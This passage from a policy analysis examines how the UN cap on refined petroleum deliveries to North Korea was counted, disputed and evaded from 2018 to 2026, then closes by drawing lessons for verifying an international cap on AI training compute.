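| 7.62 | The Council's ratio for crude | 428,243 | 85.6% | 75 per cent |
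| 8.0 | Industry product basket | 449,655 | 89.9% | 75 per cent |
| 8.33 | China's reports since 2021 | 468,204 | 93.6% | 90 per cent |
| 8.4 | Petrol, as given by the Panel | 472,138 | 94.4% | 90 per cent |
| 8.5 | Petrol, as given by UN statisticians | 477,759 | 95.6% | 95 per cent, deliveries must stop |

At 8.0 barrels per ton, the total was only 345 barrels short of the level that required the 90 per cent notice. The 95 per cent notice was due at any rate above about 8.45 barrels per ton, which lies between the two standard figures for petrol. Deliveries would have had to be almost entirely petrol to reach that rate, which is unlikely for a country that also needs diesel and heavier fuels.

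Talmon and Dickmann-Peña are right that declared sales never passed 500,000 barrels at any conversion rate in the Panel's range. Reaching that figure in 2019 would have required about 8.9 barrels per ton, and even aviation petrol is not that light. But suppliers have to stop at 475,000 barrels, and in 2019 the margin below that point was small. If the whole supply had been petrol at 8.4 barrels per ton, another 341 tons would have triggered the 95 per cent notice, and Russia and China together declared an average of nearly 4,700 tons a month that year.

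The Committee could have acted cautiously without an exact density, either by publishing a range or by counting every ton at the petrol rate until the supplier showed that the product was heavier. If it had counted every ton at the Panel's petrol rate of 8.4 barrels, the Secretary would have issued both warnings in 2019 but not the order to stop. Suppliers would also have had a reason to say what they were selling, because declaring a heavier product would have used less of the allowance. Members would still have had to adopt such a rule by consensus.

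### Which ton?

Takeuchi gives lower rates in her main text, about 7.7 barrels per ton for petrol, 7.1 for kerosene and 6.8 for diesel. In a footnote, she gives 8.5, 7.8 and 7.5 barrels per *metric* ton for the same products. Each of the lower rates is about 0.907 times the higher one. An American short ton (2,000 pounds) is about 0.907 metric tons, so the rates in her main text are evidently for short tons.

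She then applies the short-ton rates to the 29,044.15 tons that Russia and China declared for the first half of 2019. This gives about 197,500 barrels if all of it was diesel and 223,639 if it was all petrol. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña say the reports are in metric tons, and at the metric rates the same deliveries come to about 217,800 barrels of diesel or 246,900 of petrol. Her conclusion that North Korea might have used nearly half its allowance by June fits the corrected figures better than her own.

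The slip doesn't make "ton" ambiguous in the reports or the resolution. If the Council had meant short tons, its limit on crude would imply 8.4 barrels per metric ton, which is the Panel's rate for petrol and far too high for ordinary crude. More recent Chinese reports also match Chinese customs records in kilograms. But the Committee needed to specify the ton as well as the conversion rate, because confusing short and metric tons changes a total by about a tenth. That would have been enough to lower the 2019 figure from 93.6 per cent of the cap to 84.9, below the 90 per cent level that triggered a notice.

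### The talks and the German complaint

On 1 February 2019 the Panel recommended that the Committee agree on a single conversion rate for all refined products, and it repeated the recommendation a year later. A single rate would have been simple but inaccurate for almost every cargo. At 8.0 barrels per ton, the Committee would have overcounted the barrels in a shipment of residual fuel oil by 25 per cent and undercounted those in a shipment of petrol by about 6 per cent. Governments that sold different products could therefore reasonably disagree about the rate.

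Russia and China were among the Committee members that had not agreed to a conversion rate. When 43 governments complained in July 2020 that North Korea had again exceeded the cap, both countries replied that any attempt to convert their figures into barrels was "ill-founded" because the Committee had not agreed on a rate.

Germany's ambassador, Christoph Heusgen, chaired the Committee in 2019 and 2020. After failing to settle the matter in the Committee, he raised it in a closed meeting of the Security Council on 17 November 2020. He then told reporters that states were obliged to report in barrels, and that Russia and China had been stalling for three years and were "politicising this topic". As a result, he said, the UN could not determine conclusively whether North Korea had reached the cap.

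China's mission answered that the resolution did not specify a unit of measurement and that the talks involved "complicated technical issues" on which differences were normal. It accused Germany of misusing its position as chair by repeatedly interrupting the discussions. Reuters reported that Russia's mission did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

China had a point about the wording, because the Council set the cap in barrels but did not expressly require suppliers to report in them. The argument about technical difficulty is weaker, because much of the difficulty came from how China and Russia reported. A seller knows whether it is shipping petrol or fuel oil, and could have named the product or converted the amount itself. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña note that commercial conversion standards existed, that Chinese and Russian energy companies used them, and that neither government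 explained why it could not report in barrels.

Heusgen in turn overstated what a conversion rate would achieve. With one, the Secretary could have added up declared deliveries and issued the resulting notices, but the Committee still would not have known how much fuel the smugglers' tankers carried. Not knowing this was the main obstacle to deciding whether total imports had exceeded the cap.

Talmon and Dickmann-Peña conclude that Russia and China used the conversion issue to prevent the 95 per cent notice, but their own figures complicate this. At every rate in the range they cite, declared deliveries stayed below the 95 per cent mark of 475,000 barrels in 2018, 2019 and the first eight months of 2020. If the Secretary counted only those deliveries, the missing conversion rate did not prevent any order to stop, though it did prevent one or both of the 2019 warnings at all but the lowest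 rates.

Their conclusion could still be right if Russia and China had other motives. At the start of 2019, they could not have known exactly how the year would end, and may have wanted to avoid the risk of a halt. They may also have cared more about smuggled fuel. An official total in barrels would have made it much easier to argue that a few tankers were enough to take North Korea over the cap, so keeping the total "pending" helped keep that argument out of the Committee. Either motive would explain the stalling, but there is no direct evidence for either.

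### The settlement

NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate* reported that the Committee eventually adopted conversion rates for five types of product, plus a "product basket" rate for fuel of an unspecified type. The Committee also converted the earlier Russian and Chinese reports into barrels.

This happened after Heusgen's complaint and probably no later than mid-May 2021. On 14 May, Nepal News' *China supplied 587 tons of refined oil to NKorea in March* (2021) cited a figure from the Committee's website of 4,893 barrels, or 587.4 tons, which is 8.33 barrels per ton. It was China's first monthly figure in six months. China was still using 8.33 in 2026, even though the mix of products in its shipments varied greatly from month to month, so 8.33 is probably the basket rate.

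Norway had taken over the chair from Germany by then. In Juul and Heimerback's *SC: Outgoing Chair Briefings* (2022), Norway's ambassador, Mona Juul, told the Council she was pleased that the Committee had reached consensus on the rate, but she did not say what had changed.

The committee most likely agreed on conversion rates because the choice no longer had much practical effect. Declared deliveries had collapsed during the pandemic, and Russia said it had sold North Korea nothing since October 2020. By mid-July 2021 suppliers had reported only 4.75 per cent of the cap, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2021), so no plausible rate would have triggered a notice that year. Having separate rates for different products also answered the reasonable objection to a single rate. The change of chair may have helped too, after such a public quarrel with Germany, but this is harder to judge.

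If 8.33 barrels per tonne is the basket rate, Russia and China accepted a count about 4 per cent higher than the industry basket rate of 8.0 would have given. For 2019, the higher rate would have triggered the 90 per cent notice and the lower one would not. A government that mainly wanted to keep the count low would have resisted the higher rate while its sales were high, but had little reason to by 2021.

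Once the conversion rates existed, outsiders could track how much of the annual cap had been used. NK News reported that declared deliveries had reached 38,334 barrels, or 7.7 per cent of the cap, by the end of August 2021. Two years earlier, it would have had to guess the type of product to make the same calculation.

### What the converted totals changed

*China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap, supplied* (Ji, 2022) gave the new totals in barrels. The table compares them with the tonnages that Talmon and Dickmann-Peña published in December 2020.

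| Year | Tons declared | Barrels after conversion | Share of the cap | Implied barrels per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 41,458.715 | 401,054 | 80% | 9.67 |
| 2019 | 56,206.92 | 466,783 | 93% | 8.30 |
| 2020 | 17,294.146 (January to August) | 148,780 | 30% | Not comparable |

The 2019 figures are consistent with each other. The converted total is 8,217 barrels below the point at which deliveries must stop, or about six days of trade at that year's average rate. If the Committee had adopted its conversion rates two years earlier, the Secretary would have had to issue both warnings, and suppliers would have had to watch each other's sales closely in December.

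The 2018 figures in barrels and tons do not match. They imply 9.67 barrels per ton, which would make the fuel lighter than aviation petrol. At 8.33 barrels per ton, the total of 401,054 barrels corresponds to about 48,100 tons, some 6,700 more than Talmon and Dickmann-Peña give. Late or corrected reports may account for the difference, or one of the sources could be wrong.

Declared deliveries in 2018 passed the level that triggers the first warning only if the converted total is used instead of the lower tonnage. The converted total also leaves about 98,900 barrels under the cap for smuggled fuel. Seven average tankers from the American table, each 90 per cent full, would have been enough to exceed the cap, compared with 12 using the lower tonnage. If each tanker was one third full, it would have taken 18 using the converted total and 32 using the lower tonnage.

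The American estimate of July 2018 also looks stronger at the later rate of 8.33 barrels per ton. The lowest American total, at 7.7 barrels per ton, was only 1.3 per cent over the cap. At the later rate, the same cargoes come to about 548,000 barrels, or 9.6 per cent over, so the Committee could have rejected seven tanker calls with average cargoes and still found a breach. An agreed rate would have removed one source of doubt about the total, but not the doubt about how much fuel the tankers carried.

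Some later estimates of smuggling may have been too high. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *North Korean Sanctions Evasion*, the Panel converted tons of refined products to barrels at 11.6 barrels per ton, the rate for liquefied petroleum gas and the highest available. Using 8.33 instead would reduce such an estimate by 28 per cent. An estimate only slightly over the cap would then fall below it, but one of more than 1.4 times the cap would still show a breach. Imports in 2020, which were found to have exceeded the cap "by several times", would therefore still be over it, though by less.

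### What the declared tons contained

A barrel total still doesn't show how much usable fuel North Korea received. Ham, a reporter for VOA's Korean service, compared China's reports for March to May 2026 with Chinese customs data and found that the totals matched almost exactly. In March, customs recorded 2,502,816 kilograms of petroleum-related exports to North Korea, and China reported 2,502.8 tons to the Committee. China appears to have added up everything that customs classed as a petroleum product, whether or not it could be used as fuel.

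| Month in 2026 | Tons reported | Barrels reported | Tons of fuel | Fuel as a share of tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 2,502.8 | 20,848 | 286 | 11.4% |
| April | 8,902.4 | 74,157 | 185 | 2.1% |
| May | 2,160.5 | 17,997 | 123 | 5.7% |
| Total | 13,565.7 | 113,002 | 594 | 4.4% |

The fuel was mostly heavy oil, with about 70 tons of aviation and similar fuel in March. Nearly all the rest was bitumen, which is used in asphalt, and lubricants or their base oils. There was also some grease and petroleum jelly. Bitumen made up almost half of the March total and slightly more than half of May's.

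China does not seem to be breaking the rule by counting these products, since the cap applies to "all refined petroleum products" and bitumen and lubricants also come out of refineries. Counting them uses up more of North Korea's allowance than reporting only fuel would. China declared 113,002 barrels for the three months, or 22.6 per cent of the annual cap, while the fuel among them came to about 4,900 barrels at the same rate, or 1 per cent.

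The Committee's rate of 8.33 barrels per ton probably overstates the volume as well. Bitumen is about as dense as water, so a ton fills roughly 6.3 barrels, and the Committee's rate overcounts it by about a third. If all 13,565.7 tons had been that dense, the three months' deliveries would have come to about 85,300 barrels, or 17 per cent of the cap. Lubricants are lighter than bitumen, so the true volume was probably between that figure and the Committee's total.

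The official percentage can therefore show how much of the legal allowance suppliers have reported using, but it is a poor measure of how much petrol and diesel North Korea has obtained. In principle, a year of large bitumen shipments could trigger the 95 per cent notice and stop lawful fuel sales, even if North Korea had openly bought very little fuel. Such small declared fuel sales also suggest that the country was getting most of its fuel from undeclared imports or from refining crude at home, but the customs data cannot show how much came from each.

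The 2026 figures also do not show what the declared deliveries of 2018 and 2019 contained. Russia supplied about four fifths of the tonnage in the first five months of 2019, and the published reports did not identify the products. China may also have changed its reporting method. NK News' *China exported over 2000 tons of oil products to N. Korea* described an earlier report for March in which China gave the Committee a lower figure than the one in its trade statistics. If China was then leaving out some of the products it now includes, its yearly totals do not all cover the same products.

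## What happened to later complaints and to the monitoring of the cap?

The Committee did not declare a breach in response to the later complaints, although more governments signed them and attached more satellite images. Russia stopped reporting its fuel deliveries to North Korea and, a month or two later, in March 2024, vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Eleven governments have since set up a monitoring team outside the UN. Declared deliveries passed 95 per cent of the cap in 2025, but South Korea's intelligence service estimates that actual imports that year were more than seven times the cap.

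### The complaints of 2019 and 2020

On 11 June 2019 the United States and 25 other governments filed another complaint. VOA reported that they listed 79 illegal deliveries since January and asked the Committee to demand an immediate halt to refined petroleum sales. The complaint did not name the suppliers. According to The Diplomat, Russia and China objected before the deadline a week later, and the Committee again made no declaration.

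The sponsors wrote that the cap was "critical to maintaining pressure" on North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Talks had been stalled since February, when a second summit between Trump and Kim broke down in Hanoi over sanctions relief. Russia and China wanted to ease the pressure, so they had a reason to refuse a halt whatever they thought of the tanker count.

An anonymous Security Council diplomat told the Associated Press that North Korea was believed to have obtained 3.5 million barrels in 2018, seven times the cap. The tankers that made the 263 deliveries in OFAC's count would have had to be about 93 per cent full on average to supply that much, or 82 per cent full if the 3.5 million barrels included declared deliveries.

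The complaint of 24 July 2020 had 43 sponsors. It listed 56 illicit shipments in the first five months of the year, with satellite images of 20 of them, according to Talmon and Dickmann-Peña. The sponsors estimated that these shipments and the declared deliveries totalled between 600,000 and 1.6 million barrels. They asked the Committee to send a notice to all states and issue a press release.

Russia and China answered on 27 July, the next working day, which left them little time to study 56 shipments. They questioned the report's objectivity and accuracy and said there were too few images to support its conclusion. They also cited the lack of an agreed conversion rate, which they had not done in their 2018 replies.

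| | July 2018 | June 2019 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | 1 | 26 | 43 |
| **Deliveries listed** | 89 | 79 | 56 |
| **Estimate in barrels** | 506,529 to 1,367,628, without declared deliveries | Over 500,000, with declared deliveries | 600,000 to 1.6 million, with declared deliveries |
| **Objections** | More facts needed, in Russia's case on every transfer | Decision premature (Russia), more evidence needed (China) | Unreliable report, too few images, no conversion rate |
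| **Declaration** | None | None | None |

### Whether more sponsors and images helped

The evidence had improved by 2020. In September 2018 the American images and storyboards covered about 4 per cent of the listed deliveries, and in 2020 the sponsors had images of 36 per cent. If the 20 photographed tankers were of average size and nearly full, they alone would have taken North Korea past the cap. But in the sponsors' lowest scenario, those 20 ships and the declared deliveries would have come to no more than about 310,000 barrels, which was below the cap. To show a breach in that scenario, the sponsors still had to count the 36 deliveries for which they had shown no picture.

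The sponsors' lowest total was 20 per cent over the cap, compared with 1.3 per cent in July 2018. Part of the increase may have come from a higher rate for converting tons to barrels. In the highest scenario, the average illicit cargo rose from about 15,400 barrels in 2018 to at least 25,900. A higher conversion rate could explain this, but so could larger ships, since foreign tankers had begun sailing directly to North Korea. If the sponsors used the Panel's rate of 11.6 barrels per ton, their lowest total would fall to between 430,000 and 475,000 barrels at the Committee's later rate of 8.33.

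Russia and China therefore had some reason to ask about conversion. They could have asked the sponsors for their conversion rate and recalculated the total, but they rejected any conversion of their own tonnages.

The extra sponsors gave the complaint political weight, but probably little new information. Most governments cannot follow tankers by satellite, so most of the 43 were presumably endorsing data that a few of them had collected. The sponsors also could not outvote opponents, because the Committee decides by consensus.

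No other joint complaint on this scale seems to have become public between 2021 and 2023, although there may have been one, since the Committee's correspondence is confidential. The Panel continued to publish estimates in its reports. According to JoongAng Ilbo's *북 4개월간 46차례 정제유 밀수…연간 도입 상한선의 1.5배 넘어*, one in the 2023 midterm report covered 46 deliveries by 25 North Korean ships between 1 January and 1 May. Nine of the ships were already under UN sanctions. The report included 46 satellite images, evidently one for each delivery.

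The 46 cargoes would have totalled 781,497 barrels if the ships were 90 per cent full, but only about 289,000 if they were one third full. The ships had to be about 58 per cent full for their cargoes to reach the cap without counting declared fuel. The images were more complete than in any earlier case, but the claim depended more on how full the ships were than the American claim of September 2018 did.

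This weakness gave Russia and China a lasting objection that better photographs alone could not remove. Still, if a shortage of evidence had been the main obstacle, their position would probably have softened as the images accumulated. They never told the Committee, at least in public, how many images or what kind of measurement would be enough.

### The end of the Panel

The Panel issued its last report on 7 March 2024. The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year, but Russia vetoed the renewal in late March, and China abstained, as the Croatian news site tportal notes. The mandate formally ended on 30 April, according to Security Council Report.

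Russia had by then stopped reporting its fuel deliveries, starting in January or February 2024 according to press accounts. On 2 May the White House said Russia had been shipping refined petroleum to North Korea from Vostochny, a port on Russia's Pacific coast. It said Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels in March alone, according to Holland's Reuters report, *U.S. White House*. That is a third of the annual cap. The Russian and North Korean missions to the UN did not immediately respond to Reuters.

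The accusation was more specific than Haley's in 2018 because it named a Russian port and a monthly volume. The United States did not publish its evidence with the announcement, so outsiders still had to trust an American figure.

An American official called the veto a calculated move to hide Russia's own violations. Russia stopped reporting, shipped the fuel and cast the veto within about three months, which is consistent with that claim. But Russia had a broader reason to protect North Korea, which, according to South Korean intelligence, had been sending it artillery shells for the war in Ukraine since September 2023. Ending the Panel also removed an investigator of those arms transfers. The veto did not keep the fuel deliveries hidden for long, as they became public within weeks.

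The veto is hard to reconcile with Russia's insistence in 2018 that the Committee wait for the Panel and rely on reported figures in the meantime. Russia has reported no deliveries since 2024, and the Panel no longer exists to establish another total. By Russia's 2018 standard, its own deliveries would not count towards the cap. They are still unlawful under paragraph 5, which exempts only fuel that suppliers report.

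The Committee continues to oversee the sanctions without the Panel, according to the UN Security Council's record of a meeting in May 2025. Neil Watts, a former member of the Panel, argued in Ham's *[인터뷰] 와츠 전 UN대북제재위 위원*, an interview from August 2026, that the Panel's closure had made it harder to investigate violations and get states to cooperate. He is clearly attached to the body he worked for, but the *Yuk Tung* case supports him, because the Panel learned the exact size of that cargo by asking traders for their records.

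At a Council meeting on 30 April 2026, two years after the mandate ended, the United States called for the Panel's return. China and Russia favoured easing the sanctions and strengthening dialogue, according to Newsbomb's *OHE*, a Greek news report. Restoring the Panel would require a new resolution, which Russia could veto again.

### A monitoring team outside the UN

In October 2024, eleven governments, including those of the United States and South Korea, announced the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over some of the Panel's work. It collects and publishes evidence from its member states. In its first report, issued in May 2025, the team concluded that Russia had supplied refined products in 2024 in amounts that "far exceed" the annual cap.

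The report put Russian deliveries at more than 1 million barrels between March and October 2024, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China reports exporting nearly 100,000 barrels of petroleum to North Korea* (2025). That is at least twice the annual cap in eight months, or about 125,000 barrels a month. The total is consistent with the White House figure for March, which would leave an average of about 119,000 barrels for each of the other seven months. This is weak confirmation, though, because the United States belongs to the Team and may have supplied both figures.

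UNITED24 Media's *North Korea Receives 1.5 Million Barrels of Russian Oil* gives a higher total of 1.5 million barrels for the whole of 2024. The Ukrainian outlet took the figure from The Moscow Times, which credited Russian state media. If Russian state media did publish it, that would be close to an official admission. But the figure also equals the Team's monthly average multiplied by twelve, so it may not be an independent estimate.

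The Panel reported on fuel imports every six months, but the Team has not continued those reports. Its October 2025 report covered North Korea's cyber activities and their links to entities under UN sanctions.

North Korea rejects the Team altogether. In January 2026, when the United States was planning a briefing at UN headquarters, the North Korean mission called the Team's activities unlawful and irrelevant to the UN. It said governments had recklessly created the body outside the UN system, that the international community could not recognise it, and that the cyber allegations were invented. At the Council meeting in April, Ambassador Kim Song called the former Panel a politically motivated plot and its closure a fair judgement of history, according to *Hàn Quốc nói về quan điểm chung sống hòa bình*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper PLO.

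The claim that the Team is illegal is weak, because the Council's resolutions bind all states to apply the sanctions and nothing in the rules on fuel forbids governments to pool evidence or publish it. The United States, acting alone, had already given the Committee its own tanker counts in 2018. North Korea is right that the Team has no UN mandate. This limits what the Team can achieve, since no resolution calls on governments or companies to answer its questions.

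The Team's composition also makes its findings easier to dismiss. Russia and China had experts on the Panel but do not belong to the Team. Its members can therefore agree on blunter language, but Russia can answer, much as it did in 2018, that its accusers are judging their own case. Kim Song's remarks suggest that UN status would not have satisfied North Korea either, since he was just as hostile to the Panel.

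### Declared deliveries in 2025

China is the only government that still reports fuel deliveries to North Korea. Its total for 2021 was only 91,909 barrels, according to Ji. The declared total for 2025 was 483,139 barrels, or 96.6 per cent of the cap. That is higher than the totals for 2018 and 2019, when Russia was also reporting. In Asia Today's *北, 안보리 규제 7배 넘는 정제유 밀반입…수출금지 광물도 ‘원산지 위조’*, the South Korean legislator Yu Yong-weon attributes the 2025 figure to states' reports to the Committee.

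The Secretary must issue the 95 per cent notice once the total exceeds 475,000 barrels, but it is unclear whether this happened. Yu used the total to argue that sanctions were failing, and Asia Today's account of his statement does not mention a notice.

Even if the Secretary issued the notice as soon as the figures allowed, it probably came too late to stop any deliveries. Despite the 30-day rule, on 23 September 2025 the Committee's website still had no Chinese figures for the months after May. Korea JoongAng Daily counted only 99,220 barrels in the figures available by then, or 20 per cent of the cap. In 2026 China filed its figures for March to May together in August, and those for June to August appeared in November. With a similar delay, the Secretary would have learned in 2026 that deliveries had passed 475,000 barrels in 2025, but the halt would already have expired on 31 December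 2025.

Prompt reports would not have made much difference that year. China declared about 384,000 barrels for June to December, a monthly rate nearly three times that of January to May. If China delivered them evenly over those seven months, the year's total passed 475,000 barrels around 26 December. The Secretary could then have stopped deliveries only for about the last five days of the year.

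China was the only supplier still reporting its sales, so it could calculate the official total without waiting for the Secretary. The total was 8,139 barrels above the level at which the Secretary gives notice, but if only declared deliveries counted, imports were still within the 500,000-barrel cap.

Very little of the 2025 total can have been petrol. Chinese customs recorded 30 tons of petrol exports to North Korea that year, all in December, and no aviation kerosene, according to VOA's *북한, 중국산 휘발유 3개월 연속 수입…승용차 9천 대분*. The article gives no figures for diesel or heavy oil, but if the mix resembled that of early 2026, North Korea used almost all of its allowance on bitumen and lubricants.

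The barrel total may also be too high. China uses a rate of 8.33 barrels per ton, at which 483,139 barrels is 58,000 tons. If all of that had been bitumen, it would have filled only about 365,000 barrels, too little to trigger the warning at 75 per cent of the cap.

### The count for 2026

By mid-November 2026 China had declared 251,242 barrels for January to August, or 50.25 per cent of the cap. Ham's *중국, 북한 정제유 공급량 유엔에 추가 보고…휘발유 등 연료성 제품 비중 증가* lists China's latest reported figures as 22,090 barrels for June, 13,313 for July and 21,010 for August. About 708 of the 6,772 tons reported for those three months, or 10.5 per cent, were usable fuel, compared with 4.4 per cent in the preceding three months.

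If deliveries continue at the average rate for January to August, the year's total will be about 377,000 barrels, just enough for the first warning. At the lower rate of June to August, it will be about 326,000, and no notice will be due.

China has also resumed direct petrol sales on a small scale. Its customs recorded about 329 tons from August to October 2026, the first time in years that it had recorded sales three months in a row. Its exports of aviation kerosene so far in 2026 came to 687 tons, after none between 2016 and 2025. In 2016, by comparison, North Korea bought about 96,000 tons of petrol from China. That is roughly 816,000 barrels at the UN statisticians' conversion rate, more than today's cap for all refined products combined.

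Customs figures show that the petrol and kerosene sales continued in September and October, but as of 23 November the Committee's count still ended in August.

### Estimates of what really arrived

South Korea's National Intelligence Service estimates that North Korea imported over 3.5 million barrels of refined petroleum from China and Russia in 2025, more than seven times the cap. Yu released the estimate in June 2026, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026). Asia Today reports that the agency also believes supplies from Russia alone exceeded the cap.

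If the estimate is right, declared deliveries accounted for less than 14 per cent of the total. The agency gave the estimate to the office of Yu, a legislator from the main opposition party, who released it to criticise the government for not imposing new sanctions. It could still be right, since it came from an agency of that government, but neither news report explains how the agency arrived at it, so outsiders cannot test it as they could test the American table of 2018.

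Satellite images offer a partial check. Ham's *올해 북한 남포 출입 유조선 최소 45척* counts at least 45 apparent tankers at the Nampo oil terminal between 1 January and 25 August 2026. At 10,000 to 30,000 barrels per ship, a range Ham takes from the Panel's old reports, they could have carried 450,000 to 1.35 million barrels in total. The low estimate is under the cap, but an average of about 11,100 barrels per ship would have been enough to reach the cap. The images may also have missed other arrivals because of clouds or when they were taken.

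This makes a breach in 2026 likely, but it does not support imports of seven times the cap. Over a full year, the same rate of arrivals would bring in between about 690,000 and 2.1 million barrels. For imports to reach 3.5 million, much more fuel would have to arrive on ships that the images missed, through other ports, or overland from Russia and China. That is possible, since Vostochny is close to North Korea's north-eastern ports and cargo from there does not have to go through Nampo.

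| Period | Declared barrels | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March to October 2024 | None by Russia | Over 1 million from Russia (Monitoring Team) |
| 2025 | 483,139 | Over 3.5 million from China and Russia (South Korean intelligence) |
| January to August 2026 | 251,242 | 450,000 to 1.35 million on tankers at Nampo (Ham) |

The estimates in the table cover different suppliers, routes and lengths of time, so they do not form a trend. They all indicate that imports probably exceeded the cap, which is more useful than any comparison between them. An estimate can also look like independent evidence when someone repeats it. For example, Watts told Ham that imports had reached about seven times the cap, but he was recalling a recent report, probably the South Korean estimate.

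Watts pointed to new oil tanks at Nampo as further evidence. North Korea enlarged its storage between 2018 and 2021 and has been building again since 2023, this time with much larger tanks. He thinks it needs them to supply marine diesel to a growing merchant fleet. North Korea would have less reason to build them if it expected the cap to limit its supplies, but empty tanks can also serve as spare capacity, and their size is not a measure of how much fuel has arrived.

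### What governments did on their own

With the Committee deadlocked, governments turned to their own sanctions. The United States and South Korea started a task force against North Korea's illicit oil purchases in March 2024. After the Vostochny disclosure, the White House promised further sanctions, coordinated with its partners. On 17 May Britain imposed an asset freeze and transport sanctions on Paekyangsan Shipping, the North Korean owner of the tanker *Paek Yang San 1*.

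The EU listed the same company in 2026 for carrying refined petroleum from Russia to North Korea. According to PortNews, the tanker delivered fuel to Nampo in February 2023, and its cargo would be about 33,676 barrels, nearly 7 per cent of the annual cap, if loaded to 90 per cent of its deadweight. This estimate implies a conversion rate of 7.5 barrels per ton, lower than the rate the US used in 2018 or the one China uses now.

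The listing freezes any assets the company has in the EU and bars anyone there from providing it with money or other resources. This could deter European banks and insurers from dealing with it. But a North Korean ship carrying Russian fuel home doesn't need to use a European port and probably doesn't need European services, so the listing is unlikely to prevent the voyage.

There is no good evidence that these measures reduced deliveries. On 9 October 2026, more than two years after the British listing, a North Korean tanker called *Paek Yang San* arrived at the port of Longkou in China's Shandong province. Ham's *북한 유조선 3척 중국 인근서 잇따라 포착…대북 유류 거래 주목* reports the arrival from public ship data but does not give the identity number that would show whether it was the listed ship. A second North Korean tanker had just left the same port, apparently for home, and a third had stopped transmitting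 its position off Zhejiang the day before. The ships may have come for declared cargoes, but they evidently had access to Chinese waters.

A reduction would be hard to detect, because the estimates are too rough to show the loss of a few cargoes and nobody knows how much North Korea would have imported without the sanctions. A listing might also raise the price of the fuel without changing the quantity.

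South Korea's own sanctions have slowed. It sanctioned 170 people, 108 organisations and 21 ships in 26 rounds between 2017 and May 2025, but Asia Today reports that it sanctioned none in the year after President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025. The foreign ministry said it could still impose sanctions but would not disclose its discussions with other ministries and friendly governments. The EU, by contrast, set up a Sanctions Office in November 2026 to coordinate its measures against Russia and North Korea (Sokolin, 2026, *EU establishes new sanctions office targeting Russia, North Korea*). The office is too new to have had any measurable effect on fuel deliveries.

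The Committee still listed ships in 2018 but has since become slower to do so. It received a proposal to list seven ships in December 2025 and had still not decided the following May. In a joint statement reported in El Balad's *بيان مشترك بين أمريكا وعشر دول عن تهرب كوريا الشمالية من العقوبات*, the United States, nine other governments and the EU's diplomatic service urged it to act. The statement dealt mainly with banned exports of coal and iron ore. The delay suggests that the deadlock now extends beyond estimates of annual fuel imports to the listing of individual ships.

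States can act against ships without the Committee. Ham mentioned in the interview with Watts that South Korean authorities had detained a ship called *Prada*. This was probably the *Sofia*, one of the seven, which is also known as the *Prada*. Cambodia has seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, according to an American government memorandum described in Kim (2026). These cases probably concerned goods leaving North Korea rather than fuel going in.

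Watts considers such detentions a strong deterrent to commercial shipowners, for whom losing a ship is serious, but says too few states carry them out. Detentions are also least likely to affect the fuel trade. Watts points out that most of North Korea's commerce is with China, so North Korean ships rarely have to enter any other country's waters. A tanker that sails only between North Korea, China and Russia can therefore avoid every port where the authorities would want to detain it.

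## What does the dispute show about enforcing a cap on AI training compute?

An agreed cap on AI training compute would, like the fuel cap, require members to settle how to estimate a total that outsiders cannot see directly and who may act on the estimate. Computing should be easier to count than smuggled fuel, because the chips it requires are scarce and could be fitted with meters. But a country bound by the cap might be able to veto any finding that it had broken it, a power North Korea never had. A fixed formula for calculating the total and a stated standard of proof would help, though probably not much if one member could still block the consequences.

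### What a compute cap would limit

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 trillion trillion. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers can estimate how much a model will need before they start training it.

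*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed compute limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has published a more detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP, and prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these figures. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is below what some developers already use, and the drafters acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

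The European Union does not cap training compute, but under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the developer. The Act is still relevant to enforcing a cap because the European Commission (2025) had to tell companies how to count training compute.

| | Fuel cap | Scher and colleagues' draft | European Commission guidelines |
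|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting** | Barrels, with no rate for converting tons | 16-bit equivalents or total operations, whichever is higher | All operations equally, at any precision |
| **Permitted error** | None stated | None stated in the definitions or the article on training | 30 per cent of the reported estimate |
| **Who finds a breach** | The Committee, by consensus of 15 members | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, by consensus | The Commission, for breaches of the developer's duties |

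*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with five families of possible AI agreements. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping each side's most important secrets safe. The United States may have faced the same difficulty of proving a claim without exposing secrets in 2018, when Russia asked for details of every tanker delivery.

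Scher and colleagues mention the North Korea sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. They compare their numerical limits with the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974. The comparisons below with the fuel cap are inferences from the two sets of rules, but the facts about computing come from the works named.

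### Which operations count

Chips can store numbers at different precisions, using more or fewer binary digits (bits). Training usually uses 16-bit numbers, but a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can typically perform about twice as many operations on the same chips in the same time. A cap on training compute therefore raises the question of whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole operation or half of one, just as the petroleum cap raised the question of how many barrels are in a ton.

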